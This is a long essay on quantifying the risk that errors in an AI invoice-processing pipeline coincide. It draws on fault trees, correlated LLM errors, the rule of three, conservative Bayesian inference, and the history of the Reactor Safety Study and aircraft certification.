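Frequent changes to AI systems are a bigger problem. When a manufacturer modifies a certified aircraft, it must at least assess how the change affects the existing safety analysis. Boeing's analysis fell behind during a certification that took about five years. An AI company can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and a customer can rewrite the agent's instructions or give it a new tool in an afternoon. Unless somebody controls these changes, the safety analysis may no longer match the system in use.

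Failure rates are uncertain even for aircraft. The FAA allows a calculated probability to exceed the one-in-a-billion limit by a factor of up to three, because component data are imprecise. The rate of mistakes in software or design is even harder to estimate, and testing every state of a complex system may be impossible. Manufacturers address such mistakes with "development assurance", a planned series of checks that the requirements are complete and that the design meets them. This works much less well for a trained AI model, because nobody wrote its internal workings line by line to meet a set of requirements.

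A model's measured error rate depends on its inputs. A model that misreads 1 in 100 printed invoices might misread 1 in 5 handwritten ones, and an attacker can choose the inputs the model handles worst. The FAA's definition of external events excludes sabotage and similar deliberate acts, so copying the aviation method directly could leave out such attackers.

### Narrowing the job

A company can reply that it is deploying an invoice reader that contains a general-purpose model, not a general-purpose agent. It can then restrict the system until the conditions hold. The invoice company could allow payments only to accounts already in its supplier records, keep the same model and instructions, and test any update with planted wrong numbers before accepting it. A misread number could then send money only to another known supplier, who would probably return it.

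This is a strong reply, and the approach is probably right for many business uses. But if 5 per cent of the invoices name an account that isn't in the records, someone must deal with 50,000 invoices a year by hand. At five minutes each, that takes more than 4,000 hours, or about two full-time employees. The company also has to wait for improvements, including security fixes, until it has retested the system. For an agent whose purpose is to handle unfamiliar tasks, such as a research assistant, restrictions this tight would remove most of the reason for having it.

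The job also has to stay narrow. Boeing first designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns and later extended it to low speeds, where it had to move the tail more aggressively. The invoice company might make a similar change after a good year by letting the assistant update the supplier records itself. The assistant could then add a fraudster's account to the approved list and pay it.

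## Estimating a combined failure from its parts

The invoice company knows three error rates but has no record of all three errors occurring on one invoice. Nuclear engineers had a similar problem in the early 1970s. They had data on pumps and valves, but no large commercial reactor of the kind they were studying had ever melted down. They estimated the chance of a meltdown by breaking it into smaller events and combining their probabilities.

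The same methods work in principle for the invoice assistant, but its three error rates are consistent with zero, one or 10,000 misdirected payments a year, depending on how often the errors occur on the same invoices.

### Fault trees and cut sets

An analyst builds a fault tree backwards, from the harm to its causes:

1. Write the harm at the top. Here it is money going to the wrong account.
2. Ask what has to happen for the harm to occur. The reading model must give a wrong number, the checking model must pass it, and the approver must accept it. All three are necessary, so the analyst joins them with an AND gate.
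3. Ask what could cause each of those events. The checking model might slip up by itself, or a confusing typeface might mislead it. Either is enough, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate.
4. Stop at "basic events", whose frequency somebody can estimate.

Suppose the finished tree has four basic events. The reading model misreads a number for reasons of its own (*r*), the checking model misses it for reasons of its own (*c*), the approver misses it (*a*), or the invoice uses a typeface that fools both models (*t*). Money goes astray if:

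(*r* or *t*) and (*c* or *t*) and *a*

A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the harm. It is minimal if every event in it is needed. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {*r*, *c*, *a*} and {*t*, *a*}. The group {*r*, *t*, *a*} also causes the harm, but it isn't minimal because the typeface would have fooled the reading model even without *r*.

Even before anyone estimates a probability, the cut sets show that an ordinary misreading leads to the combined failure only if two safeguards miss it, while a misreading caused by the typeface does so if just the approver misses it.

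To add numbers, suppose the typeface appears on 1 invoice in 1,000 and always fools both models. It then accounts for about a tenth of each model's errors, and each model errs for its own reasons on 0.9 per cent of invoices. If the basic events are independent, the probabilities in each cut set multiply:

- {*r*, *c*, *a*}: 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.01, or about 1 payment a year.
- {*t*, *a*}: 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 payments a year.

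An analyst who had not considered the typeface would draw a tree with one cut set and report one misdirected payment a year instead of 11. The interaction failure, in which a fraudster's clean invoice gets the label "confirmed", is even easier to leave out because no component makes an error. It would appear in the tree only if the analyst listed conditions, such as "the checking model skips confirmed numbers", as well as mistakes.

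### Event trees

An event tree runs forwards. It begins with a first fault and splits at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works. With the company's ordinary error rates, a year looks like this:

- The reading model gets 10,000 invoices wrong.
- The checking model catches 9,900 of these and misses 100.
- The approver catches 99 of those and misses 1.

The rate at each split should describe the cases that actually reach it. In symbols, with R, C and A for the three errors and a vertical bar for "given that":

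P(R and C and A) = P(R) × P(C | R) × P(A | R and C)

This formula is true whether or not the errors are independent. The mistake is to use the checking model's general miss rate, 1 in 100, instead of its miss rate on numbers that the reading model has already got wrong. If that rate is 40 in 100, 4,000 wrong numbers a year reach the approver. If the approver misses 5 in 100 of these after seeing a green tick, the company loses 200 payments a year.

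### The same error rates, from 0 to 10,000 failures

Full independence gives the familiar figure of one failure a year: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 invoice in a million.

Even if we don't know whether the failures are related, counting gives an upper limit on the chance that all three happen together. Every invoice on which all three fail is also an invoice on which the reading model fails, and there are only 10,000 of those. The chance therefore can't exceed 1 in 100, and it is that high if all three fail on exactly the same invoices.

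For the lower limit, count successes. The chance that at least one part gets an invoice right can't be more than the sum of the three chances of success. With error rates p₁, p₂ and p₃, this gives:

P(all three fail) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

For the invoice company, the right-hand side is −1.97, so the only lower limit is zero. Zero is also possible in practice, because an approver who reads every smudged invoice twice might catch all the numbers that are hard for the models.

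Independence is therefore a single point in a wide range, and in this case it is very close to the bottom.

Engineers often account for dependence between parts with a beta factor. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes it as the probability that a common cause makes the other parts fail too. The simplest version divides each part's failures into a share that happens independently and a share, beta, that affects every part at once. If each part fails on 1 in 100 invoices and beta is a tenth, the shared cause makes all the parts fail together on 1 in 1,000 invoices. The independent failures, 0.9 per cent in each part, coincide less than once in a million invoices. The total is still about 1 in 1,000, or about 1,000 misdirected payments a year.

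| Assumption | Chance per invoice | Misdirected payments a year |
|---|---|---|
| The three errors never coincide | 0 | 0 |
| Independent errors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| A tenth of each model's errors come from one typeface, which doesn't affect the approver | about 1 in 93,000 | 11 |
| A tenth of all three parts' errors come from one cause | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| The three errors always coincide | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |

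The shared cause is equally common in the two middle cases, but the estimate rises from 11 to about 1,000 because the cause now also affects the approver, as a badly faded scan might. The estimate is also nearly proportional to beta, so if a company guesses beta, its estimate is little better than a guess.

Correlation is another way to describe dependence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models, where ρ is the correlation between their errors:

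P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is what we would expect if the errors were independent, and the second is the excess due to correlation. If two models each err on 1 invoice in 100, the expected number of joint errors is 100 a year under independence. A correlation of only 0.1 raises that to 1,090. When errors are rare, a weak correlation can affect the number of joint errors much more than the individual error rates do.

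### Do language models make the same mistakes?

The 60 per cent figure that Reid and colleagues cite comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The study used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two gave the same answer to the questions that both got wrong.

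The 60 per cent figure comes from the smaller set of models, where random guessing would have given 33 per cent. On the larger set, the wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for those similarities. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

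This gives the invoice company one part of what it needs. Suppose its checking model reads each account number again from the invoice and compares the result with the first model's reading. A wrong number then gets through only if both models misread the invoice and both produce the same wrong number. The company would still have to find out how often both models misread an invoice.

Other studies measured joint errors directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items. For each item, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer that 100 people chose most often counted as correct. Each model was wrong on between 28 and 36 per cent of items. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

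Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes by dividing the number of judges by 1 plus the average correlation times the number of other judges:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, compared with the more than 99.9 per cent expected of independent judges.

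One objection is that some items are hard, so models can get them wrong together without sharing a particular flaw. Kohli sorted the items by how much the human labellers disagreed and found that this disagreement explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the shortfall on the main dataset, though it explained more on others. The objection makes little difference to the invoice company, because misreading a smudge still sends the money to the wrong account, even if any reader would have struggled with it.

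### Why testing pairs is not enough

A careful company might test its components two at a time. That can still miss the failure of all three. Imagine two versions of the company, in each of which every part errs on 10,000 invoices a year:

- In version A, all three parts fail together on 100 invoices, and their other errors never overlap.
- In version B, each of the three possible pairs fails together on a different 100 invoices, and all three never fail at once.

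In both versions, every pair fails together on exactly 100 invoices, as independence predicts, so an evaluator who tested the pairs would find nothing suspicious. But version A loses 100 payments a year, while version B loses none.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail. The effect also appeared when Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted only 2.3 per cent. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

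The question format also mattered. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right. When Chen removed the options and asked for free answers, no model was right on 12.7 per cent of the questions. With 67 models and a few options, at least one model will usually guess correctly. An account number is a free answer, so a lucky guess is much less likely to protect the invoice company.

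### Does a second opinion still help?

Checkers can still be useful. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated an experiment from 1986. In the original, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. In the new version, AI coding agents wrote the programs in three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed an initial screen and went on to a million test cases.

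Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, whereas independent errors would have produced 115. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the written specification, a common cause that remains whichever programmers are chosen. But taking the majority answer from groups of three programs reduced average failures from 387 per million cases for a single program to 131 for a group. About two-thirds of the possible groups had no failures.

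Evidence is mixed on whether choosing the second model from a different family helps. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, training simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, the share rose slightly. The researchers conclude that a checker's accuracy matters more than its family.

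That conclusion may not apply to the invoice company, whose models err much less often. If each model errs on 1 invoice in 100, the formula above gives about 3,660 joint errors a year at a correlation of 0.36 and 2,670 at 0.26. This 27 per cent reduction would be well worth having if the second model costs no more and is equally accurate. However, nobody has shown that the correlations would be the same for such rare errors.

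A checker that works in a completely different way may help more. In Yang's tests of safeguards on AI agents, two AI judges that each missed 10.5 per cent of dangerous actions together missed 5.2 per cent. When one of the judges was combined with a fixed set of rules, the pair's miss rate was close to what it would be if their failures were independent. This is a reason for the invoice company to add a plain database lookup of each account number before adding a second language model.

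### The Reactor Safety Study

The best-known attempt to estimate the risk of a disaster without precedent is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. MIT professor Norman Rasmussen led the work. Jackson and colleagues took the study as an inspiration for their workshop paper on AI risk models. They call it the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure.

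Rasmussen's team put the chance of a complete core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They also estimated that, with 100 American plants, a person's chance of dying in a reactor accident in a given year was less than 1 in 5 billion, far lower than the chance of being killed by lightning.

The study met heavy criticism. A panel from the American Physical Society objected that the team had counted only deaths in the first 24 hours, although radioactive contamination could cause cancers years later. The Commission then set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in September 1978. It concluded that the uncertainties in the study's accident probabilities were "in general, greatly understated". The group left open whether the probabilities themselves were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Commission accepted many of the group's points and withdrew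 any endorsement of the study's executive summary.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a small opening. The operators responded wrongly, and part of the core melted. The accident supported the study's earlier claims that a small leak was more likely than a large one to start an accident, and that analysts had to allow for operators making mistakes.

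Three Mile Island supported the study's description of how accidents happen much more than its estimate of 1 meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years. American plants had run for only a few hundred reactor-years. If the estimate were right, 400 reactor-years would have had about a 1 in 50 chance of producing a meltdown, so even one accident might suggest that the estimate was too low. But the estimate was for a complete meltdown and this one was partial, and a single event is compatible with a wide range of rates.

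The study also included tsunamis among the hazards to coastal plants, but rated the risk negligible because a plant's design had to allow for the largest waves. In 2011 a tsunami overtopped the defences of the Fukushima plant in Japan and flooded backup generators for several reactors at once. The study covered American plants, so this doesn't refute its figures. But it shows that an estimate can miss a common cause of failure if it assumes the design will withstand a hazard instead of including the probability that it won't.

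The method outlived the controversy. By the 1990s every American nuclear plant had submitted an analysis of this type.

### Current models of AI risk

Several groups are adapting these methods to AI, mostly for much larger harms than lost payments. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) begins with the reasons for caution. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts and combine their failure rates, as they can with the generators, lines and breakers of a power grid. An AI system may also fail in new ways that no diagram contains.

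These objections apply more to the inside of a model than to the invoice process, where an analyst can measure each model's error rate without looking inside it. In the paper's own method, assessors look for hazards in a system's capabilities, knowledge, connections to the outside world and areas of impact. In one step, they ask how risks from one of these might amplify risks from another. They then place each risk in a broad band, typically a factor of ten wide, and write down their assumptions. Broad bands reflect the uncertainty better than a precise figure, but they don't remove the problem of dependence. The estimates for the invoice company run from 1 to 10,000 a year, so an assessor would still have to choose among several bands.

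*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, goes further and presents a method for estimating risk numerically. An analyst describes one scenario, such as a criminal group using AI to extort money from companies. Experts then estimate how many groups would try, how often, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage would follow. Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, as in the event tree formula, so the method does not treat the steps as independent.

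The model leaves out other links, such as the one between how easy an attack is and how many groups would presumably attempt it. It also treats alternative routes to the same goal as independent unless they share a step, which can make its estimates too high. If an attacker has two routes, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, independence gives a 75 per cent chance that at least one works. If the same defence blocks both routes whenever it blocks either, the true figure is 50 per cent. Assuming independence therefore tends to overestimate the chance of harms that need only one of several routes to work, and to underestimate the chance of failures that need everything to go wrong.

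The authors acknowledge that they favoured scenarios with historical precedents, which they consider reasonable for forecasts of about a year. That choice could exclude a combination with no precedent before anyone estimates its risk.

SaferAI applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine human experts made estimates for one of them, and language models simulating security experts made estimates for the other eight. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine, but advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. Simulated experts that run on the same language model may also share its mistakes.

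### Bayesian networks

SaferAI combines its estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which events influence which others. The analyst gives each event a probability for every combination of the events that point to it. This lets the analyst represent a common cause directly.

Suppose 1 in 100 of the company's invoices uses a confusing typeface, and each model misreads half of those. On the other invoices, each model errs about 1 time in 200, so its overall error rate stays at 1 in 100. If the models err independently within each group of invoices, the network makes about 2,500 joint errors a year instead of 100. An approver who misses 1 in 100 of these would lose 25 payments, and one who misses 5 in 100 after seeing a green tick would lose about 126.

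The network can also work backwards, from a failure to its possible cause. An invoice has a 1 in 100 chance of having the confusing typeface. Once we know the reading model has misread the invoice, that chance rises to 1 in 2. The chance that the checking model also fails then rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4, although neither model has influenced the other.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI system's risk has become unacceptable, with phishing as the example. However, an event with ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024 separate probabilities. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so they struggle to represent two agents that keep reinforcing each other's errors.

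Simpler models avoid this work by giving each component its own share of the risk. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) adds up the risks from a system's data, hardware and models, and includes any interactions in those three figures. It presents this as a first approximation and does not claim that the components are independent. The total could still be right if someone had measured the joint losses, but a manager who saw only the three figures would not know which combination to fix.

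### Most models still assume independence

The September 2026 workshop paper from Jackson and colleagues reports that most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, an assumption it calls "rarely justified". In its example, an AI model good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware avoid detection. An analyst who treats the two skills as unrelated will underestimate the chance that an attacker gets both from the same model.

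Assuming that parameters are independent is practical because it avoids having to guess how they are correlated. A risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated. If nobody has data on those correlations, including them means adding 45 guesses, which may make the estimate more uncertain. The paper gives this as a reason for using smaller models, and for building several with different assumptions to see whether they lead to the same decision.

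The invoice company can do this with the figures it already has. Phoning suppliers before paying into new accounts covers its cost if it prevents three losses a year, so the single loss expected under independence doesn't justify it. If a tenth of the models' errors come from one typeface, the company expects 11 losses, and the calls are worthwhile if they prevent at least three. At 1,000 losses, the calls are clearly worthwhile. The company needs evidence that the true figure is not 1, but it can decide to phone without knowing whether the figure is 11 or 1,000.

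## What the absence of an incident can show

The vendor of the invoice assistant might cite two different kinds of evidence to claim that this failure is ruled out. It has a certificate of conformity to the standard, and the failure has never happened. The clean record is easier to assess, because anyone who knows how many invoices it covers can turn it into a number. Without that count, the record means very little, since a vendor that has handled 50 invoices and one that has handled 50 million can both truthfully say that the failure has never happened.

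### The rule of three

Say the company has paid 10,000 invoices with no combined failure. If every invoice has the same chance *p* of the failure, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record over *n* invoices is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

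*p* ≈ 3/*n*

When a system has had no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 invoices without a failure, the limit is 3 in 10,000, or 300 misdirected payments a year if the system handles a million invoices a year. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record this long would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time. This doesn't mean that 300 is likely, since a system that never fails would produce the same record.

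The same arithmetic appears in an annex to IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the figures for different targets. For example, supporting a failure rate of 1 in a million takes 3 million failure-free results at 95 per cent confidence and 4.6 million at 99 per cent.

A clean record can also be compared with the earlier estimates for the invoice company, which ran from one misdirected payment a year to 1,000 and beyond:

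| If the true rate were | Chance that 10,000 invoices are clean | Chance that a million are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 99 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 11 a year | 90 per cent | about 1 in 60,000 |
| 1,000 a year | about 0.00005 | practically zero |

So 10,000 clean invoices are strong evidence against the estimate of 1,000 failures a year, but they barely help to distinguish 11 a year from 1, which the company needs to do to decide whether to phone suppliers. A clean year would largely settle the question, provided that someone would have noticed any failures.

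Suppose the company would notice only a fifth of the failures, perhaps because some suppliers are slow to chase a missing payment. The rule of three then limits only the rate of noticed failures, and the limit on all failures is five times higher, at 15 in 10,000, or 1,500 a year. The record no longer rules out the estimate of 1,000 a year, because the chance of an apparently clean record at that rate rises from 0.00005 to about 0.14. Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection of failures for this arithmetic. A company that can't meet this condition could at least ask a random sample of suppliers whether their money arrived, and adjust the limit accordingly.

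### Why testing can't establish extreme reliability

This company would take three years to process three million invoices, which is slow but possible. For much rarer failures, the observation would take far too long. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for some time without failing. On their assumptions, the program has a 50:50 chance of running for the same length of time again before its first failure. An observer who wants a 50:50 chance of a billion hours without failure must therefore first watch the program run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

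Strong beliefs about the program beforehand can shorten the wait, but the conclusion then rests mostly on those beliefs. In one example, the target is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, so the observer has to believe more or less from the start that the program meets the target.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion using classical statistics. They calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for one failure of a system that has a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait is more than a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

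They allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive an input but that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of a million years. The invoice models come close to this exception. At one second per test, they would process 3 million planted invoices in about 35 days. But the combined failure also involves the approver, who would need three working years to review the same invoices at seven seconds each.

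Faster computers have made long simulated tests much more practical since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the program that marks the test results is reliable. If that program has the same flaws as the invoice models, it will mark their wrong answers as right, and 3 million "clean" results will be very weak evidence that the models are reliable.

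Butler and Finelli show that multiplying the error rates of separately tested parts can dangerously understate the risk of a combined failure, even when the parts have never been seen to fail together. Suppose each of several backup programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But suppose they share a flaw that raises the true rate to once in 10 million hours. A tester who ran them for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure, and could conclude that they are independent and report a risk hundreds of times too low. The invoice company would make the same mistake if it took 10,000 clean invoices as proof that its three error rates can be multiplied.

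Measurement can still be useful for ordinary harms. Littlewood and Strigini stress in their review that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system, the claim and the budget. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that where measurement is possible, a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Measurement is possible for the invoice company, whose target of 1 in a million invoices is far less demanding than the aviation limit of 1 in a billion flight hours.

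### Combining the certificate with the record

The vendor might reply that the certificate and the clean record should be considered together. The certificate gives grounds for thinking that the failure can't happen, and the clean record gives some reassurance in case it can. Together they make a better argument than either does alone, and the argument can be given a reasonable mathematical form.

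In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a "prior", which states how probable each possible failure rate is, and updates it as results come in. Hardly anyone can justify a prior in that much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, considers every prior that fits those beliefs, and reports the worst result that any of those priors gives.

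The simplest version comes from Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. Let *z* be the assessor's initial confidence that the system is free of the fault, so that the failure can never happen. If the fault is there, let *q* be the failure rate. After *r* clean invoices, the chance that the next *m* will also be clean is:

[*z* + (1 − *z*)(1 − *q*)^(*r* + *m*)] ÷ [*z* + (1 − *z*)(1 − *q*)^*r*]

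The assessor doesn't know *q*, so the method uses whichever value gives the lowest answer. Suppose the initial confidence is 90 per cent and the company has 10,000 clean invoices. For the next 10,000 invoices, the worst value of *q* is about 1 in 14,000. A fault at that rate would have about a one-half probability of staying hidden so far, and could still appear in the next batch. Even with this value, the chance that the next 10,000 are all clean is at least 97 per cent.

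Over the next million invoices, the guarantee drops to between 90 and 91 per cent, barely above the assessor's initial confidence. If the initial confidence had been 50 per cent, the two guarantees would be 83 and 52 per cent. A short clean record is therefore quite informative about the near future, but the long-run guarantee depends almost entirely on the initial confidence.

Rushby and colleagues think this is roughly how aircraft certification works in practice. Flight tests can support a prediction for the first six months with a small number of aircraft, though not for the whole life of a fleet. Those six months then provide evidence for the next, larger step. The invoice company could expand the same way, doubling the number of invoices at each stage. The 97 per cent guarantee holds for each doubling as long as the system stays the same and no failure appears.

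The vendor still has to justify the 90 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for confidence based on a method's past successes. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To reach 90 per cent, the vendor would need eight similar systems built to the same standard, all known to be free of this failure. A certificate for a management system does not provide this evidence. The 2011 review found that even users of IEC 61508, which deals directly with safety functions, did not agree on what reliability they could claim from following it.

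Cautious assumptions can greatly increase the number of clean results an assessor needs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many it would take to be 99 per cent sure that the next 46 results will be clean too. With one standard prior, the answer was 4,602. When they kept only a rough outline of that prior and took the worst case, it rose to between 39,000 and 47,000. In the simple version above, a single failure also reduces the guarantee to zero, because it would prove that the fault exists and the assessor has stated no belief about how often a faulty system fails.

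The method is "conservative" only in the sense that it gives the worst answer compatible with the assessor's stated beliefs. If the 90 per cent figure is wishful thinking, the result will be too optimistic.

### When the record no longer applies

All these calculations assume that future invoices resemble past ones, that each invoice is a separate trial, and that the system stays the same. Each assumption can be wrong at the invoice company.

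Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as past ones, not just a similar one. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The operating records contain no such episodes, because nobody counts maintenance as normal use. A new customer whose data occasionally includes that combination will see failures that do not appear in the record, even though all the other inputs are the same.

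The assumption of separate trials fails if invoices come in groups. Suppose the 10,000 invoices came from 500 suppliers, each of which always uses the same layout. If each layout either always fools both models and the approver or never does, invoices after the first from each supplier add no information. For new suppliers, the company therefore has only 500 trials, and the limit is 3 in 500 instead of 3 in 10,000. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks from AI agents, also accounts for grouping. It derives its test cases from 76 source tasks and calculates margins of error by resampling whole tasks, because cases from the same task are not independent.

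Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, used conservative Bayesian inference and let an assessor hold some doubt that successive results are independent. As clean results accumulated, the worst-case confidence first rose but eventually fell towards zero. A very long clean run may mean that the system is reliable, or that it has been in an easy stretch where successes follow one another, and the worst-case calculation gives more and more weight to the second explanation. Because this result concerns the worst case, it doesn't justify preferring short records, but it is a good reason to check whether a long one includes some difficult months.

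A model update, the most common problem for AI systems, can break all three assumptions at once. The record belongs to the old model, and different invoices may be difficult for the new one, so a typeface that never caused trouble can start to. The new model may also share more blind spots with the checking model than the old one did. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair can make a program worse, with no upper limit on how much. They cite evidence that in some large, much-repaired systems, a further fix was as likely to do harm as good.

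Restarting the count after every update is cautious, but it limits what a company can ever show. If the invoice company's supplier updates a model every month, no version handles more than about 83,000 invoices. A month without errors then supports an upper limit of 36 misdirected payments a year, and the count restarts before the company can show a lower limit. Ten years of such months would not support a claim of 1 in a million for the current version, unless the company could also show that the updates had not made misdirected payments more likely.

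Throwing away the whole record seems wasteful if there is good reason to think the change was harmless. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, use conservative Bayesian inference to count old evidence in part. In their example, a self-driving car with a clean winter record now has to drive in summer, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. 1,000 clean winter scenarios then count for about as much as 120 clean summer ones, and the benefit of more winter driving levels off.

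That calculation covers a change of season with the same car and software, and the paper leaves software updates to future work. An assessor may well find it harder to justify 90 per cent confidence in a new model than in better weather. The general approach still seems sensible: the company should say how confident it is that the update did no harm, and why, before it counts the old record as evidence.

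### What "ruled out" could mean

The vendor's conclusion, "it is ruled out", could mean any of these:

- **Proved impossible under stated assumptions.** The assistant has no means of changing the account number on a payment, so a misread number can't misdirect one.
- **Shown to be rarer than a limit.** With 95 per cent confidence, the failure affects fewer than 3 invoices in 10,000.
- **Judged negligible.** The company expects to lose less than €30,000 a year this way and has decided to accept that.

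A record with no incidents can only set an upper limit on the probability of failure, and that limit is valid only while its assumptions hold. The record can't prove that failure is impossible, because the limit (about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, after *n* trials without a failure) never reaches zero. It also can't show by itself that the risk is negligible, since that also depends on how much harm a failure would do.

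People often present a judgement as if it were a measurement. Littlewood and Strigini criticised the guidance for certifying aircraft software on these grounds. Its drafters had concluded that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence, so they set no numerical requirement and described good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that a very low failure probability was still required, but certification now relied on methods that could not demonstrate it. In 2011 they suggested that regulators could set a less strict target for some new systems and openly defend it as a decision about acceptable risk. The invoice vendor could likewise say "we think this is rare enough to accept", which would prompt the customer to ask how serious the consequences would be if the vendor were wrong.

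### Removing a link by design

The claim that a failure is "ruled out" in the strict sense is strongest when the design removes a link in the pathway. Suppose the assistant passes on only a supplier's name, an invoice number and an amount. A separate, conventional program looks up the account number in the supplier records, which the assistant has no permission to change. On a single invoice, the reading model can still misread the account number, the checking model can miss the error and the approver can approve the payment. The payment still goes to the right account, because the misread number never reaches the bank.

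This argument doesn't depend on error rates, whether the errors are independent, how many invoices the company has processed, or whether the supplier has just replaced the model. Even a model that misread every invoice could not misdirect a payment by this route. This is a large advantage over a clean record, which a single update can make obsolete.

Engineers have recommended such designs for decades. *Design for Validation* says that a system's reliability should not depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately. The overlap between the errors of two language models and a tired approver is one such quantity. Littlewood and Strigini recommend placing separate functions on separate hardware, so that errors have no hidden path from one to another. They also suggest arranging the surroundings so that the software need not be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidance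 of the time did this by assuming that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, whatever its makers claimed, so other safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

A small, conventional lookup program is also much easier to verify than a language model. Engineers could prove mathematically that no output from the assistant can alter the account number. But as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, not to the product in the real world. Better proof tools reduce the risk of a mistake in the proof, but they don't help if the description leaves something out.

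Ladkin and Littlewood describe a case in which the developer of some moderately critical software assured assessors that it didn't depend on GPS signals. The software had no need for location data and used no outside functions known to rely on GPS, and the developer had deliberately tried to avoid any such dependence. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly, even though the developer had removed every link it knew about.

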